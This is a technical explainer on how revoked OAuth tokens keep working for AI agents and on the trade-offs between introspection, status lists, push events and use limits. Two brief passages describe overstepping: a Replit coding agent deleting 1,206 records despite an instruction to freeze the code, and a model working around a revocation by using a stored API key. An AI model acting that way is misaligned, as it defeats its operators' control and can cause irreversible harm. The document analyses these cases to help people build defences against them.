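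The hardest objection to answer is that each service has to take part. According to *Mission-Bound Authorization Capability Model*, an organization benefits from the first level of adoption, which requires changing only the server that issues tokens. Services that don't support Missions can keep checking ordinary OAuth permissions. The Mission still controls whether the assistant gets new tokens, but its finer limits may have no effect. An expenses API that checks only for a general permission to file claims would accept a claim for 5,000 euros, despite the Mission's limit of 1,500.

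For a company with one authorization server for its internal tools, that first level alone would be a large improvement. It would help Dana much less, because her services belong to separate companies that would each have to upgrade their authorization servers. Until they do, a broker that tracks tasks is more practical for her. The blog series behind the proposal, *Mission-Bound OAuth*, ends by questioning whether Missions belong in OAuth.

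### Status of the proposals

None of the three designs is a standard, and no working group appears to have adopted any of them. The only working-group document here is ID-JAG, which concerns trust between companies and doesn't define tasks.

| Proposal | Latest revision found | Expires | Standing | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-Bound Authorization | 00, 6 July 2026 | 7 January 2027 | Individual draft | None listed |
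| AAuth Mission | April 2026, "exploratory" | Expired 4 October 2026 | Author's own draft | None known to its author in April |
| AAuth Protocol | 05, 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 | Individual draft | Not covered here |
| DAAP | 02, 30 August 2026 | 3 March 2027 | Individual draft | Grantex, partial |
| ID-JAG | 04, May 2026 | 22 November 2026 | OAuth working-group draft | Not covered here |

Grantex is Kumar's own project. He describes it as an incomplete reference implementation, and in the August revision he changed its reported status from conformant to partial. In April, the IETF listed his March version as an individual draft outside any of its publication streams.

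## How a service finds out that a token has been revoked

After Dana revokes all her agents' access, one grant or one Mission, the assistant may still have an access token with a valid signature that hasn't expired. The expenses API can refuse that token before it expires only if it finds out about the revocation. The API can query the issuer, download a list of revoked tokens, receive a notice or just wait for the token to expire. The company that runs the API chooses the method, and Dana usually can't see which one.

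Tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol have the same choice. The protocol's June 2025 revision required them to validate access tokens and to reject any meant for another server, but it didn't require them to check with the issuer whether a token had been revoked.

Suppose Dana's revocation always ends the refresh token, so the assistant can't renew its access. The revocation window then depends on how long the API keeps accepting the current access token.

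### Checking the signature until the token expires

An API that validates self-contained tokens on its own takes three steps:

1. It downloads the authorization server's public keys in advance and stores them.
2. On each call, it checks the token's signature, issuer, intended recipient and expiry time.
3. If all four are in order, it accepts the call.

None of these steps would reveal a revocation. A revoked token with a lifetime of *L* can keep working for up to *L*, or *L*/2 on average if Dana revokes it at a random moment. For one-hour tokens, that is up to 60 minutes, and 30 on average. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 used to work this way, and by default users could keep their access for up to an hour after an administrator revoked it.

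The average window is longer when Dana revokes several tokens at once, because it lasts until the last one expires. For *n* tokens with lifetime *L*, issued at unrelated times, the average is *L* × *n*/(*n* + 1). If all three of the assistant's services rely on signatures and one-hour tokens, the last token expires an average of 45 minutes after Dana revokes them.

The method adds no network request to a call, and calls keep working while the authorization server is down. Shortening the token lifetime *L* reduces how long a revoked token keeps working, but gives up some of these advantages. *N* agents with one token each make *N*/*L* renewals per unit of time. For a thousand agents, that is about one renewal every four seconds with one-hour tokens, but 17 a second with one-minute tokens. Shorter lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the authorization server. A ten-minute outage would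 interrupt about a sixth of agents with one-hour tokens and all agents with five-minute tokens.

In an emergency, the issuer could withdraw its signing key. That would invalidate every user's tokens, but an API with a stored copy of the key would still accept them until it downloaded the issuer's keys again.

### Querying the issuer on every call

The standard for querying the issuer is RFC 7662, a finished IETF specification. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defined the exchange as follows:

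1. The assistant presents its token to the API.
2. The API sends the token in a POST request to the authorization server's introspection endpoint, along with credentials of its own. The credentials prevent strangers from trying out possible tokens until they find a valid one.
3. The authorization server checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it and whether this API may accept it.
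4. The server returns a JSON object whose `active` field is `true` or `false`.
5. The API accepts or refuses the call.

A positive reply can also contain the token's permissions, user, client and expiry time. A negative reply should contain only `"active": false`, so that it doesn't disclose the server's internal state. The API therefore can't report to the assistant whether Dana revoked the token or it expired. McGuinness's Mission draft is an exception, because it also returns the Mission's state.

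Introspection also works with self-contained tokens. The API can check the signature and expiry first, and query the issuer only about tokens that pass.

The window is then very short, but a call can still succeed if Dana revokes the token after the server has sent a positive reply and before the API acts on it. The reply itself can also be wrong. Richer requires a server whose tokens can be revoked to check for revocation, and warns that an API may make a wrong decision if the server skips an applicable check. If the server keeps several copies of its database, a query may reach one that hasn't yet received the revocation.

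Each call requires one query to the authorization server, so if *N* agents each make *r* calls a second, the server receives *N* × *r* queries a second. A thousand agents working at the assistant's pace of two calls a second would generate 2,000 queries a second.

Each call also has to wait for its query. The delay depends on how far away the server is and how busy it is. If a query took 20 milliseconds, an agent making 100 calls one after another would wait an extra two seconds. The server would be handling about 40 queries at any moment (2,000 per second × 0.02 seconds). If the server were on another continent and a query took 200 milliseconds, the agent would wait an extra 20 seconds, and about 400 queries would be in progress at any moment.

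The API needs the endpoint's address and credentials that the authorization server accepts. Richer leaves both to whoever deploys the system. Setting them up is easy for Dana's expenses system, where one company runs the API and the authorization server, but takes more preparation when an API accepts tokens from many outside issuers.

### Caching the answer

An API can reduce the load by storing each positive reply for *c* seconds and not asking about that token again during that time. Suppose *c* is 60, the API stores a reply at 10:00:00, and Dana revokes the token at 10:00:05. The API accepts the token until 10:01:00, which is 55 seconds too long. This delay is at most *c* seconds, and averages *c*/2 for an agent that makes calls continually and a single cache. Richer forbids storing a reply beyond the expiry time it contains, so a cache can't extend a token's life past its expiry.

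If each agent has one token and uses it at least once every *c* seconds, the load falls from *N* × *r* queries a second to *N*/*c*:

| Cache time | Longest window | Queries per second, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to zero | 2,000 |
| 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 200 |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 17 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.3 |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.6 |

A five-second cache removes 90% of the queries. Extending it to a minute removes another 9% but lets a revoked token keep working for up to twelve times as long, so an API with busy agents has little reason to start with a long cache.

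The saving depends on how many separate caches the API has and how often each agent calls it. If the API runs on ten machines with separate caches, and each agent's calls reach all of them, a 60-second cache still leaves up to 167 queries a second. If an agent calls only once every five minutes, the cache saves no queries, because the stored reply has expired by the next call.

One-minute tokens that the API checks only by signature have the same maximum window as a 60-second cache and cause the same 17 requests a second. But short tokens require every agent to renew its access each minute, and a fault during renewal can disconnect it. With a cache, the API makes the requests instead, and it can choose a different *c* for each kind of call. Richer advises designers to choose a cache time based on how sensitive the resource is and how likely a revocation is during that time. Highly sensitive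 systems can disable caching.

### Downloading a list of token statuses

An API can also download the status of many tokens at once. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), an earlier IETF draft for a list of revoked OAuth tokens expired without adoption. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, propose a more compact list that covers access tokens as well as digital identity documents:

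1. When the authorization server issues a token, it assigns the token a position in a long row of bits. It puts that position and the list's web address in the token's `status` claim.
2. The server compresses the list, signs it and publishes it.
3. When the assistant presents the token, the API first checks the signature and expiry as usual.
4. The API downloads the list or uses a stored copy. It checks the list's signature and confirms that the list is the one the token refers to.
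5. The API reads the value at the token's position. A 0 means valid and a 1 means revoked. Lists with at least two bits per token can also use 2 for suspended.

Because most bits are 0, the list compresses well. Looker and colleagues calculate that a list for one million tokens takes up 13.7 KB if 1% are revoked, not counting the signature and other metadata. A compressed list of the revoked tokens' 128-bit identifiers would take up 157.7 KB.

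If the server publishes a new list of revoked tokens every *p* seconds and the API stores each copy for *c* seconds, a revoked token can keep working for up to *p* + *c* seconds. Suppose both are 60 seconds and the server publishes a list at 10:00:00. Dana revokes the token at 10:00:01, too late for that list. The API downloads the list at 10:00:59, a second before the next one comes out, and uses it until 10:01:59, so the assistant keeps its access for almost two minutes after Dana revokes the token.

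An API can shorten the window by timing its downloads. The list contains its creation time, `iat`, and a `ttl` value, which gives the time to wait for the next version. Looker and colleagues recommend waiting for `ttl` from the moment of download, which spreads out the load. For critical uses, they also describe checking at `iat` + `ttl`. In Dana's case, the API would then check for a new list at 10:01:00 and find her revocation in it, so the window would be about one minute.

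These values have to suit the lifetime of access tokens. The draft's sample list has a `ttl` of 43,200 seconds (12 hours). That may be reasonable for an identity document that lasts for years, but an API that stored the list for 12 hours would miss almost every revocation of a one-hour token.

The load no longer depends on how many calls the agents make. If ten API machines each download the list once a minute, the server receives one request every six seconds, however many agents there are. Another company can host the list, because the signature lets the API detect any changes. The issuer also learns less about Dana than it would through introspection, because a download doesn't show which of the million tokens the API is checking.

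With a status list, the server can mark all of Dana's tokens as revoked, or only those of one agent or one Mission, provided it has recorded which positions on the list belong to each. Agents use up many positions, because every renewed token needs a new position. A thousand agents, each holding one five-minute token at a time, would use 288,000 a day. The server can stop publishing a list once all the tokens on it have expired, so it could start a new list every few hours.

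The suspended status might help if Dana wants to pause an agent while she investigates. But Looker and colleagues warn that statuses other than valid and invalid can reveal private information to anyone who reads the list. A token's holder may also download the list, so a thief could notice a revocation before every API had acted on it and use the token in the time left.

The proposal is much closer to becoming a standard than the drafts designed for agents. Bastian, Looker and Bormann (2026) received notice on 4 June that their proposal had joined the queue of the RFC Editor, who prepares IETF standards for publication. In November 2026 it was still there, in the first round of editing.

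### Receiving a notice of the revocation

With the three online methods described so far, the API has to request the information. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) specifies the event channel that Global Token Revocation can use for its completion notice. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, or CAEP (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines what some of the events on that channel mean. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced in September that it had approved both as Final Specifications.

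The sender, called the transmitter, might be the expenses system's authorization server or the identity provider at Dana's employer. The expenses API is the receiver. A revocation then reaches the API as follows:

1. The API sets up a stream with the transmitter in advance.
2. When Dana's session ends, the transmitter creates a signed "session revoked" event that identifies her.
3. The transmitter pushes the event to the API, or the API collects it the next time it polls for new events.
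4. The API checks the signature and records that it must reject Dana's tokens from before the revocation.

The API must keep that record until the last of those tokens expires and share it with all its machines. If a machine restarts and loses the record, it may accept those tokens again. A receiver can also store the event without enforcing it.

A push takes *d* seconds to arrive and *q* seconds to process, so the window is *d* + *q*. If the API polls, the window also includes the time until its next poll. Polling once a minute is therefore about as slow as a 60-second cache, but one request covers all users. Polling is the default if the API doesn't specify a method when it sets up the stream.

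The event can include an `event_timestamp`, the time of the revocation, which lets the API measure the delay. In Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's sample event, which uses invented times, the transmitter created the notice 168 seconds after the revocation. An API that counted only from the notice's creation would underestimate the delay by that amount.

If a notice is lost, the API keeps accepting the token until it expires, which can take up to *L*. Even if this is rare, it can account for most of the average window. Suppose 1% of notices are lost and the rest take effect within five seconds. With one-hour tokens, the average window is about 23 seconds (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,800), and 18 of those seconds come from the lost notices. With five-minute tokens, the average falls to about 6.5 seconds. It therefore makes sense to keep tokens short-lived even if the push normally works.

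A failed stream is also hard to notice, since an hour without events may mean that nobody revoked anything or that the connection is broken. To check, the API can request a verification event, a test message that the transmitter must send through the stream. If the message arrives, the stream is working now, but earlier notices may still have been lost.

### What CAEP events can identify

CAEP covers "human or robotic users", but none of its eight event types reports the end of one OAuth grant. A "token claims change" event can identify a single token, but it reports that information in the token has changed, not that the token is invalid. The "session revoked" event is closest to what Dana needs, but a service still has to decide whether an agent that works overnight with a refresh token counts as part of her session.

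*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) specifies a minimum that different vendors' products should support. Except in test messages, the formats it requires for identifying the subject of an event are `email` and `iss_sub`, which Global Token Revocation also uses. Both identify Dana but not the assistant. If the calendar's server sent such an event because she had revoked the assistant's grant, nothing in the event would show that the coding agent should keep its access to the API. Two companies could agree on a more precise identifier, but they couldn't assume that other products would support it.

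The profile sets no deadline for delivering events. A product can also comply without supporting session revocation, because Tulshibagwale and colleagues require support for only one of three use cases: session revocation, changed credentials, or changes in a device's compliance with security rules. A buyer should therefore check which events a product supports. The July 2026 text was still a draft, and the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) scheduled a vote on final approval for 26 September to 10 October.

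### Continuous Access Evaluation at Microsoft

Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation uses the push method on a large scale. The identity provider, Entra ID, notifies services such as Exchange and Teams when they should stop accepting a user's tokens. The services can also report changes to Entra ID, such as a new network location.

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* aims to respond to critical events in "near real time", but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes while an event propagates. This figure is Microsoft's own, not an independent measurement. A token that expires after 15 minutes would have the same maximum delay without any notices, although most notices presumably arrive much sooner. Rules about network addresses take effect instantly, probably because the service itself can compare each call's address with the rule.

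Microsoft combines the notices with longer-lived tokens. Graslie, in the newsletter article *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, writes that software supporting the feature receives access tokens that last up to 28 hours, while other software keeps the default of one hour. She argues that the longer token is safer because Microsoft can end it at any time. This holds only if the notice arrives. If 1% of notices were lost and the service had no other check, a revoked 28-hour token would keep working for an average of about eight and a half minutes, compared with 23 seconds for a one-hour token.

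In the first rollout, Microsoft acted on five events: a user's account is deleted or disabled, the password is changed, multi-factor login is turned on, an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens, or a high risk to the user is detected. All five concern the whole user, so they would help if someone took over Dana's account, but not if the aim were to disconnect only the assistant.

An agent with its own identity in Entra ID is easier to single out. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, a guide to connecting its identity software to Entra ID, describes how the feature applies to a service principal, an application's own account. If an administrator disables or deletes that account during a long operation, the operation fails. This could be used to stop an agent halfway through a job, though someone might then have to repair the unfinished work.

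Coverage also varies within Microsoft's own products. In Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business apps, only the Dataverse database supports the feature, according to the platform's *Continuous access evaluation* page. An agent that used both Exchange and a Power Platform service other than Dataverse could lose its mail access within minutes but keep the other connection until that connection's token expired.

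### When the issuer is unreachable

Richer doesn't specify what an API that relies on introspection should do when it gets no reply. If the API refuses the call, a fault at the authorization server stops every agent. With an authorization server that is available 99.9% of the time, the API would be out of service for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the API allows the call after checking only the signature, agents can continue working, but a revoked token may work until it expires. An attacker with a stolen token would then have a reason to overload the authorization server.

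The risk of allowing calls depends on what has failed. If the authorization server is completely down, Dana can't revoke anything there, so the API can miss only revocations made shortly before the outage. If the server works but the API can't reach it, Dana may get confirmation of a revocation that never reaches the API. The second fault is more dangerous, but it can look the same as the first from the API's side.

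A compromise is to accept a recent positive reply for a further *g* seconds and refuse tokens that the API hasn't checked recently. With a 60-second cache and a four-minute grace period, a revoked token can keep working for at most five minutes during an outage. When the API refuses a call for this reason, it should return status 503 (service temporarily unavailable), because a 401 error would prompt the assistant to renew its token at the same unreachable server.

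The issuer of a status list can set an expiry time, `exp`, after which nobody may rely on the list. If the issuer publishes a new list every minute and each one expires after ten minutes, an API could keep using its stored copy through a short outage. Looker and colleagues recommend rejecting a token if the API can't complete the status check, but they use "should", so an API may make exceptions for harmless calls.

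An API that relies on pushed notices allows calls by default during a failure, because it doesn't check each call with the authorization server. To reduce this risk, it could switch to introspection when an expected verification event doesn't arrive.

### Choosing a method by the consequence of the call

The comparison below assumes one-hour tokens, 60-second caches, status lists published every minute, and pushes that take five seconds. It also assumes a thousand agents making two calls a second to an API that runs on ten machines with a shared introspection cache. With every method, a token stops working no later than when it expires.

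| Method | Longest window | In the example | Load on the issuer, besides renewals | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | *L* | 1 hour | None | Calls continue until the token expires |
| Introspection on every call | Time between the reply and the action | Usually under a second | 2,000 queries a second | The API must refuse or allow each call |
| Introspection with a cache | *c* | 60 seconds | 17 queries a second | Same, once the stored reply expires |
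| Token Status List | *p* + *c* | 2 minutes | One download every 6 seconds | The API can use its copy until `exp` |
| Pushed events | *d* + *q*, or *L* if the notice is lost | 5 seconds, or 1 hour | One notice per revocation and receiver | No notices arrive, and calls continue until expiry |

An API can use different methods for different calls. The expenses API could use cached replies when the assistant reads a claim, but introspect the token every time the assistant files one, and refuse the filing if it can't reach the issuer. If 5% of the 2,000 calls a second file or change something, the API would send 100 fresh queries a second for those and at most 17 for the rest, about 6% of the load of checking every call. A revoked agent could still read claims for up to a minute but could file almost none.

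The same division would work for Dana's other services. The mail API should check the token before it sends an email, because that is hard to undo. For a new calendar entry, which is easy to undo, a status list that is two minutes old may be good enough. The API should decide which method to use, since it receives the actual request, whereas a compromised agent could describe a payment as routine.

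Reading data can also do harm. The Drift intruder's export from Cloudflare took just over three minutes, so even a token that expired after five minutes could have lasted long enough. An API could treat bulk exports like payments and introspect the token again after every few hundred records.

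## What a delay costs when an agent calls repeatedly

How much an agent can do in a revocation window depends on how often it calls. An agent with *k* parallel workers, each making *r* calls a second, can make at most *k* × *r* × *W* unauthorized calls in a window of *W* seconds.

Dana's assistant is a single worker that makes two calls a second. If the expenses API checks only the signatures of one-hour tokens, the assistant can make up to 7,200 calls after she revokes its access. With five-minute tokens it can make up to 600, and with a 60-second introspection cache, up to 120. Ten workers sharing the token could make ten times as many.

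Suppose mail and calendar refuse the assistant's calls within a minute, but expenses accepts them for an hour. Dana's safe estimate is still 7,200 calls, because the assistant can redirect all its calls to expenses, not just the third that normally go there. A rate limit at the API would make the estimate firmer. If the API accepted at most one call a second for each token, the assistant could make no more than 3,600 calls in the hour, however many workers shared the token.

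The formula measures delay only from when the issuer records the revocation, and the time before anyone notices a problem can be far longer. Verik Editorial's *The Revocation Horizon* describes a breach at Vercel, a web hosting company, in which an attacker used OAuth tokens stolen from an AI tool that an employee had connected. The tokens were stolen in February 2026, and Vercel disclosed the breach in April. An agent making two calls a second could make about 10 million calls in two months. Faster token checks wouldn't have shortened that period, because nobody had revoked anything yet.

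### How fast agents call

Two calls a second is fast for an agent that uses a language model to decide on every call. SyFI's *TraceLab* (2026), a dataset from a research group at the University of Washington, covers 52 users' everyday use of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with 743,819 tool calls. On average, the model spent 10.3 seconds generating output at each step and the tools ran for 16.7 seconds. With about 1.1 tool calls per step, that is roughly one call every 24 seconds.

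| Caller | One-hour window | Five-minute window | 60-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, one call every 24 seconds | 150 | 12 | 2 or 3 |
| Dana's assistant, two calls a second | 7,200 | 600 | 120 |
| Ten workers at the assistant's pace | 72,000 | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Automated job, 100 calls a second | 360,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 |

The average doesn't show bursts, and the number of API calls per tool call varies. One tool call may only read a local file, while another may start a script that sends thousands of requests without consulting the model again. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of API calls within seconds. A thief with a copied token doesn't have to wait for the model either. An operator should therefore estimate the damage from the highest rate the API will accept rather than the agent's usual rate.

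### Parakhin's simulation

*The Bureaucracy of Speed*, a March preprint by Okta data engineer Parakhin (2026), simulates how many unauthorized calls different kinds of credentials allow. It compares a token to data in a processor's cache. Each core keeps copies of data from shared memory, and a copy becomes out of date when another core changes the original. Similarly, a token is a copy of a permission that the issuer may have since withdrawn.

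The simulation compares four strategies:

- **Fixed lifetime:** the credential works until it expires.
- **Periodic check:** the agent checks at set intervals whether the credential is still valid.
- **Immediate broadcast:** the issuer notifies the agents as soon as it revokes a credential.
- **Use limit:** the agent has to renew the credential after a set number of calls.

Parakhin tested them in three scenarios. In the first, a single agent synchronizes sales records at 100 operations per tick, the simulator's unit of time, which has no fixed length. In the second, someone compromises a payment agent at a bank, and the revocation has to reach a chain of agents. In the third, an agent suddenly starts making 12 calls a tick, and a monitoring system revokes its access automatically. Parakhin ran each combination ten times with different random seeds, 120 runs in all. The average numbers of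 unauthorized operations were as follows, with the settings in brackets:

| Scenario | Fixed lifetime | Periodic check | Immediate broadcast | Use limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sales agent | 6,000 (60 ticks) | 2,400 (every 23 ticks) | 500 (5-tick delay) | 50 (50 uses) |
| Bank | 29.9 (120 ticks) | 35.3 (every 40 ticks) | 14.9 (10-tick delay) | 32.3 (60 uses) |
| Sudden burst | 2,950.8 (3,000 ticks) | 10.8 (every 10 ticks) | 108.0 (10-tick delay) | 16.0 (100 uses) |

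Nothing in the sales scenario is random, so all ten runs gave identical results. The figure of 6,000 is 100 operations × 60 ticks, and 500 is 100 × 5. The exact match shows only that the program follows Parakhin's formulas, although Parakhin takes it as confirmation of the formulas themselves. The runs don't measure how real agents or servers behave. The match for periodic checks also depends on an inconsistent network delay, which Parakhin's formula adds to the check interval. Parakhin used a delay of one tick to get 2,400, but the scenario's delay is five ticks, which would give 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800.

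The 120-fold difference between 6,000 and 50 also follows from the settings. At 100 operations per tick, the agent uses up its 50 operations in half a tick, so it has to renew its credential twice per tick. A credential that lasts half a tick would give the same limit of 50. Either way, the agent renews 120 times in 60 ticks, while a 60-tick credential needs one renewal.

Parakhin estimates the overhead of the 50-use limit at 2%, because one operation in 50 requires a renewal. That figure leaves out the time spent waiting for renewals, which Parakhin assumes take one tick each. If the agent stops work during each renewal, it works for half a tick and then waits for a full tick, so it runs at a third of its normal speed. It could avoid the wait by renewing early, but if it obtained 50 new uses while it still had ten left, it could make 60 unauthorized calls.

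The real advantage of a use limit is that it still holds if the agent is faster than expected. If the sales agent sped up tenfold, a half-tick lifetime would allow 500 unauthorized operations, while the use limit would still allow only 50. For slow agents, a use limit can be the weaker protection. In the bank scenario, the agents took so long to spend their 60 uses that the use limit did slightly worse than the fixed lifetime. (The fixed lifetime also benefited from the timing. The revocation came when the credentials had only 20 ticks left. Just after a renewal, the same pace would have led to about 180 unauthorized operations.)

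It therefore makes sense to give a credential both limits. If it allowed 50 uses and lasted five minutes, Dana's assistant could make at most 50 more calls, which would take 25 seconds. A coding agent that called every 24 seconds would lose access after about 12 calls, when the five minutes ran out.

In the burst scenario, the periodic check did best. Parakhin's results list delays of 10.0 ticks for the broadcast and 1.9 ticks for the periodic check, and the code repository for *The Bureaucracy of Speed* confirms 108.0 and 10.8 as the numbers of operations. Parakhin also reports a 184-fold improvement of the use limit over the fixed lifetime, but the fixed-lifetime credential was set to last 3,000 ticks and the simulation stopped after 300, so it never expired. A longer simulation would have shown an even larger improvement.

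Parakhin says the best strategy depends on the situation, but concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second shouldn't have credentials limited only by time. None of the scenarios tests that threshold, and the simulation covers at most ten agents.

### Who counts the uses

South's suggestion of limiting the number of operations, from October 2025, predates Parakhin's study. South argued that expiry by time suits fast agents poorly, but didn't specify a token format or a protocol. For Dana's expenses connection, a use limit might work like this:

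1. The authorization server issues a credential for 50 calls.
2. Each accepted call uses up one of them.
3. After 50 calls, the expenses API refuses the credential, and the assistant asks the authorization server for another.
4. The server checks whether Dana has revoked the grant. If she has, it refuses.

Renewal can be automatic, in which case the limit restricts only what the assistant can do after a revocation. If Dana had to approve each new batch, the limit would also reduce the damage done before anyone noticed a problem.

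In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own uses and asks for a new credential when none are left. A compromised agent could ignore the count. If the credential were a self-contained token with "50 uses" written into it, a thief could also make ten copies, and each would appear to have 50 uses. The limit is reliable only if the API or a gateway in front of it counts the uses.

If there are several gateways, they also have to coordinate. Otherwise, five gateways that each count to 50 would let the assistant make 250 calls. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), an October preprint, describes two solutions. The first is a shared counter, which must check and reduce the number of remaining uses in a single step so that two gateways can't both accept the last one. The second is to give each gateway its own share, such as ten uses. This avoids a query on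 every call, but if all the assistant's calls reach the same gateway, it runs out after ten while the other gateways still have 40 uses left.

A shared counter can be fast. The prototype in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a June preprint, took 3.2 milliseconds to record that a single-use authorization had been used. But a gateway that contacts a shared counter on every call could check for revocation at the same time. With that online check in place, a use limit adds little protection after a revocation. The limit is still useful for capping an agent's calls before anyone decides to revoke its access.

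The count must also carry over when the assistant gets a new token. Suppose Dana authorizes one hotel booking and the assistant receives a single-use token. If the booking times out and the assistant gets a new token, it can book a second room without using either token twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, an August 2026 preprint, proposes keeping the count in a lasting record on the server, separate from any token. In its tests, an ordinary server-side ledger gave the same protection as the preprint's own design.

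Agents that share a budget also need a common record. Zhou and Zhang describe two agents that share permission to buy one item. If the service checks each agent separately, both may buy it. An agent should therefore reserve the purchase before making it, so that the other cannot buy the item too.

### What online validation costs an agent

A query to the issuer can noticeably delay ordinary software that makes many quick calls. The delay matters less for an agent that uses a model before each call, because the model takes much longer than the query. *Securing the Agent*, a May 2026 preprint on document retrieval and tool use in companies, measured about 14 milliseconds for a round trip to the authorization server. The model took 3 to 7 seconds through an outside API and about 450 milliseconds on the system's own hardware.

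Policy checks that look at each action take longer. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a March preprint, tested a cloud service that approves or refuses individual tool calls. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 77, not counting the network trip between the agent and the service. The same check was slower on the local machine, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because each check started a separate Python process.

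The table shows how much either check would slow down an agent that made one check per step:

| Time per step without the check | Added by a 14 ms check | Added by a 53 ms check |
|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds, SyFI's average for model and tools | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 4.6 seconds, SyFI's median for the model alone | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 450 milliseconds, a model on local hardware | 3% | 12% |
| 100 milliseconds, a scripted call without a model | 14% | 53% |

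Researchers disagree about whether agents spend most of their time on the model or on tools. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), a May preprint, attributes 71% to 98% of running time to the model. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), an August preprint covering ten applications, found that tools and other components took most of the time, and SyFI's data show the same. Either way, a revocation check of 14 or 53 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds spent on model or tool work.

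Slow agents also put less load on the issuer. At SyFI's average pace, a thousand agents would generate about 41 introspection queries a second, compared with 2,000 at the assistant's pace. A 60-second cache would reduce the 41 to about 14 but lengthen the revocation window. An API therefore has little reason to cache replies at SyFI's pace, unless the calls come in bursts.

Scripts are the exception, because a script that makes 1,000 calls in a row and waits 53 milliseconds for a check on each one takes almost a minute longer. For reads, the API could check periodically instead of on every call. The Sovereign Execution Broker prototype fetched the current revocation state every five seconds and was rejecting all requests within 5.2 seconds of a revocation, or 2.6 on average. Dana's assistant could make about ten calls in that time.

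Another approach avoids the query. According to Verik Editorial, Deochake's May 2026 preprint describes credentials that stop working unless a controlling party keeps issuing short-lived proofs called heartbeats. Services check these with a stored key and their own clock. In tests with agents, the method made tool calls take 0.71% longer, and the agents completed no tool calls after revocation. However, a fault in issuing heartbeats would also disconnect agents that nobody had revoked.

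### When a single call does the damage

The number of calls is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the expenses API caps each claim at 1,500 euros, and 5% of the assistant's calls file claims. In a 60-second window, the assistant makes 120 calls and files six claims, worth up to 9,000 euros. If an attacker controls the assistant, all 120 calls could be claims, worth up to 180,000 euros. A credential limited to 50 uses would still allow claims worth up to 75,000 euros. Parakhin acknowledges that a use limit restricts the number of operations, but the attacker can still choose the most harmful ones.

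The expenses API could limit each kind of call separately, such as 50 reads but only one new claim per credential, and cap the total value of claims. It could also hold a payment for longer than its revocation window and check the authorization again before sending the money, so Dana could stop a claim the assistant had already filed.

Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* reports that in July 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted 1,206 database records within seconds, ignoring an instruction to freeze the code. Parakhin cites the incident as an example of the harm slow revocation can cause, but it fits poorly because the agent was misusing access it still had. Faster revocation would have helped only if someone had noticed and acted within those seconds. Denying the agent permission to delete live data, or requiring a person to approve each deletion, would have been more effective.

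Reads can be irreversible too. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access doesn't recall information that has already reached its recipient. Parakhin makes the same point about an agent that has read 50 records. The first read of each record matters most, since rereading it reveals nothing new. If the assistant has read a password in Dana's mail, she has to change the password even if revocation is instant.

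### How agents respond to a refusal

When the expenses API finally rejects a call, the assistant's software usually tries to renew the token, as it would after an ordinary expiry. If the renewal fails, the software might stop, try again or start a new authorization.

Repeated attempts do no direct harm as long as the API refuses them, but they add load during an incident. If an operator cuts off a thousand agents and each keeps trying twice a second, the service must reject 2,000 calls a second. Failed renewals may also burden the authorization server just as administrators need it to revoke other grants. Software can limit this by doubling the wait after each failure. Starting with a one-second wait, an agent would make 12 attempts in an hour instead of 7,200.

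Requesting a new authorization is riskier because the server may restore access without asking Dana, or she may approve the request without thinking. The assistant's software should therefore treat a refused renewal as a possible revocation and wait for Dana to reconnect the service herself.

If credentials have a use limit, the software also has to distinguish an exhausted credential from a revoked one. Both make the next API call fail, but the authorization server renews only the exhausted one. The operator should tell the model when a renewal has failed permanently. If the model receives only a general error, it may treat the refusal as a technical fault and try another way to get access, such as a stored API key.

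A missing reply can cause more damage than a clear refusal. Suppose the expenses API files a claim, but Dana's revocation cuts off the assistant before it receives confirmation. The assistant can't tell whether the claim went through, so it may file the same claim again if Dana later reconnects it. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, agents facing this uncertainty proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of cases, across 10,152 recorded runs. The remedy is to give each claim a permanent identifier and have the API reject duplicates, even those sent with a new token.

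## Delegated and queued work that survives revocation

Suppose Dana's assistant passes part of her trip planning to a booking agent that her employer runs for all its staff. The booking agent reserves a hotel room in Lisbon and queues a message for a worker program to confirm the room at midnight. At 18:00 Dana revokes the assistant's access. By 18:01 every service rejects the assistant's token, but the worker still confirms the room at midnight.

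Faster token checks wouldn't have prevented this, because the worker never presents the assistant's token. Zhu and Wang describe several ways in which authority can outlast the token that started the work:

| What remains | Why revoking the original token may not end it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent's own token | It is a separate credential, perhaps from another server | The issuer also revokes tokens derived from the same authorization |
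| A token that an agent narrowed offline | The issuer has no record of it | It expires, or services check the tokens it came from |
| A queued job | The queue has already accepted it, and the worker may use its own credentials | The worker checks Dana's authorization before running the job |
| A timer, or a webhook that a service calls when something happens | It starts new work later without a request from the agent | Someone deletes it, or the service checks the authorization each time |
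| A reservation or request that a provider has accepted | The provider may not look at the token again | The provider cancels it |

### Tokens narrowed without the issuer

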